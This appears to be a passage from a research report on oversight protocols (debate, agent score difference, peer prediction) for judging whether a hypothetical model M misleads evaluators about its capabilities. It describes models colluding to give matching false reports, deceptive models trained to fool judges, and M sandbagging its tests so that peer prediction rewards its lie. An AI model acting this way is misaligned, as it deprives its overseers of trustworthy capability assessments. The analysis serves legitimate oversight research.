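Wei Dai also doubted that many claims could survive. A debate about one computer program might draw on a perfect source of answers about whether programs eventually stop. Only a tiny share of those answers would bear on that program, so the opponent could overrule all of them. The proponent could then win only by proving the claim without the source.

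Neither of Irving's suggestions for setting $\varepsilon$ removes this objection, which also applies to M because questions about M are a tiny share of everything people might answer. Staff could count only questions about AI evaluations, which would make it harder for the opponent to overrule everything relevant. But they would then need evidence that evaluators rarely err on those questions, where M's cues would do the most harm.

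### Measuring how far a protocol favours truth

Staff can also measure whether a protocol rewards honesty in practice. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

The first probability is what the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI system has argued for it. The second is what the judge assigns to the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. The two come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in log probability is $\log 0.8-\log 0.6\approx0.29$.

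A judge can be accurate just by deferring to a system that is usually honest. The agent score difference detects this deference because it measures how much better the system scores by telling the truth than by lying. A judge who believes everything rewards both equally, so the difference is zero.

Suppose M tells the truth 90% of the time, and the judge's beliefs are the 0.8 and 0.6 above. On average, the judge gives the right answer a probability of $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.4=76\%$. If a more confident tone raises the two beliefs to 0.9 and 0.75, that average improves to 83.5%, but the agent score difference falls to 0.18, so M has less to lose by lying.

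Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, using models that are now old. Debate scored highest. Letting the judge question a single adviser scored lower than giving the judge no argument, which is a reason for caution about letting experts question only M. The measure is also limited because researchers have to instruct a model to argue for the false answer, and a model that chose to deceive might argue differently.

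### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large test of debate with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 non-experts to each choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half held a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the basic version, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

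| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser, assigned the true or false statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

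The improvements in the basic version and in the weighted vote were statistically significant. Talking to the single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate.

The comparison between debate and the adviser is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, and people who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% when they guess again. After the intervention, the groups were only nine points apart. Judging by the percentages, each group probably contained fewer than 100 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

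Discussion added almost nothing to the accuracy of the discussion groups, whose members were already right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and before talking. Weighted voting did better, although Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from answers already collected rather than running separate voting groups. For M's panel, this would favour counting private answers after a debate. The experiment did not test groups in which one member knew an important fact that the others lacked, where discussion is more useful.

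An earlier paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), studied people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which short debates also failed to improve people's answers to reading-comprehension questions. A 2023 experiment found a benefit when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. If so, letting M's opponent run its own tests on M would be more useful than letting it only comment on the digest.

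### Debate with LLM judges

The results were more mixed when Carro and colleagues replaced the people with language models. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the judges started with high accuracy, so they had less to gain than the people did.

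A possible explanation comes from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model of each pair proposing and criticising answers and the weaker one judging. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in the other two, where critic and judge were about equally good and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

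Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a simple test. Before adding an opponent, M's developer could check whether the opponent spots misleading digests about earlier models more reliably than the experts do. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent criticism may be enough.

### Scoring reports by what they predict

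With peer prediction, nobody has to judge whether a report is good. Several participants answer the same question, and each earns a score for how much its answer helps to predict what the others said. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, a separate model, here called the predictor, estimates the probability of participant $t$'s answer, $A_t$, before and after seeing participant $s$'s answer, $A_s$. Participant $s$ earns

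$$\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t)$$

averaged over the other participants and, if there are several, over the predictors. A helpful answer raises the predicted probability and earns a positive score. An answer that changes nothing earns zero.

Suppose M and another model, N, each study M's work and report whether M is "capable" or "not capable". Before seeing any report, the predictor gives each answer a probability of 50%. If both models report honestly, they agree 80% of the time. M's score is therefore $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$ when its report matches N's and $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.92$ when it does not. The table assumes that N reports honestly.

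| What M reports | Chance of matching N | M's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Its real conclusion | 80% | 0.19 |
| "Not capable", whatever it found | 50% | −0.22 |
| The opposite of its real conclusion | 20% | −0.64 |
| Something irrelevant | None | 0 |

M does best by being honest, even though the predictor has no knowledge of research. A halting style would help M only if it made N's report easier to predict.

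In this example, M does best by being honest provided that N is honest, M and N do not coordinate, and the predictor is right about how often honest reports agree. The standard theorem assumes that the participants and the predictor share beliefs about how answers are related. Under that assumption, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains nearly the best strategy when differences in belief are limited, provided there are enough participants and predictors, all drawn from the same population. With figures like those in the example and small differences in belief, their formula requires more than 600 of each to ensure, with 95% probability, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the proof would not cover a panel of nine.

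### Training and evaluating models with peer prediction

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had several copies of the model answer each question and trained it to prefer the answers with higher peer-prediction scores, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The predictor used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to rate the answers.

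LLM judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction scores still separated the two when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. A weak predictor can't work out the answer for itself, so it relies on the other reports. This increases both what an honest report can contribute and the damage a misleading one can do.

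The pattern is uneven in the detailed results. The table shows how often an honest copy of Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than a deceptive copy, where 50% is chance.

| Predictor | Participant's size relative to predictor | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 19 times | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 times | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 times | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2 times | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Equal | 74.1% |

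A developer would therefore have to test a predictor on questions with known answers before relying on it. Results also varied by subject. Average peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematics topics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether M could replace a researcher requires a forecast, and these experiments don't show how well the method works for forecasts.

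All the models tested are now old, and most of the deceptive ones were following instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also used the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, whose misleading answers arose from ordinary training. They found a similar advantage for weak predictors with that model.

### Collusion

Both protocols depend on participants not working together. If M and N always report "not capable", their reports always match and each scores 0.47, more than twice the honest score. Their scores would fall to zero if the predictor accounted for this habit, because "not capable" would already be the predicted report. But if both always report the opposite of what they found, they agree 80% of the time and still score 0.19, the same as if they were honest.

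Qiu and colleagues saw a related effect without any explicit agreement. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when only one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

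Debaters have less reason to collude within a single debate, because whatever one side gains the other loses. But they might care about what happens after the debate. If M's opponent were a copy of M and both favoured release, the opponent could hold back its best argument. Staff could choose an opponent from another developer, then check its effort by giving it digests they know are misleading.

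### Shared errors

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with shared weights, data or training may also make the same mistakes without colluding. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 89.55%, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes.

Panels can also spread an error. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs and had them discuss each debate in panels of seven. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and adopted a correct one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, which also had different personas, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. A mixed panel seems safer, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

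Shared errors are especially harmful in peer prediction, which rewards reports that help predict the group's reports. Suppose all nine experts read M's digest and eight are swayed by it. The ninth still thinks M is capable but expects the others to answer "not capable". If the predictor doesn't know about the digest, the ninth expert will lose 0.92 points per colleague by answering honestly and gain 0.47 by answering falsely. Collecting the reports before anyone reads the digest would avoid this.

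### Biases that remain

Neither protocol deals with every bias that could affect M's panel.

| Source of bias | With debate | With peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An anchor in M's digest | The opponent can explain the number, but it may still pull estimates | Remains if everyone saw it |
| Order effects | Remain, and speaking order can add another | No side-by-side choice, but question order still matters |
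| A convenient reference class | The opponent can propose another | Remains if most participants use the same class |
| Question wording and response options | Remain | Remain |
| Evidence that M selected | The opponent can add what M left out, if it has access | Remains if everyone relies on the same selection |

Sandbagging is a problem for both debate and peer prediction. If M deliberately fails its tests, other models that study the results will conclude that it can't do the work. M's false statement that it can't will then predict their reports well, so peer prediction will reward the statement. A debate opponent could expose the lie only if it could run M and draw out the hidden ability.
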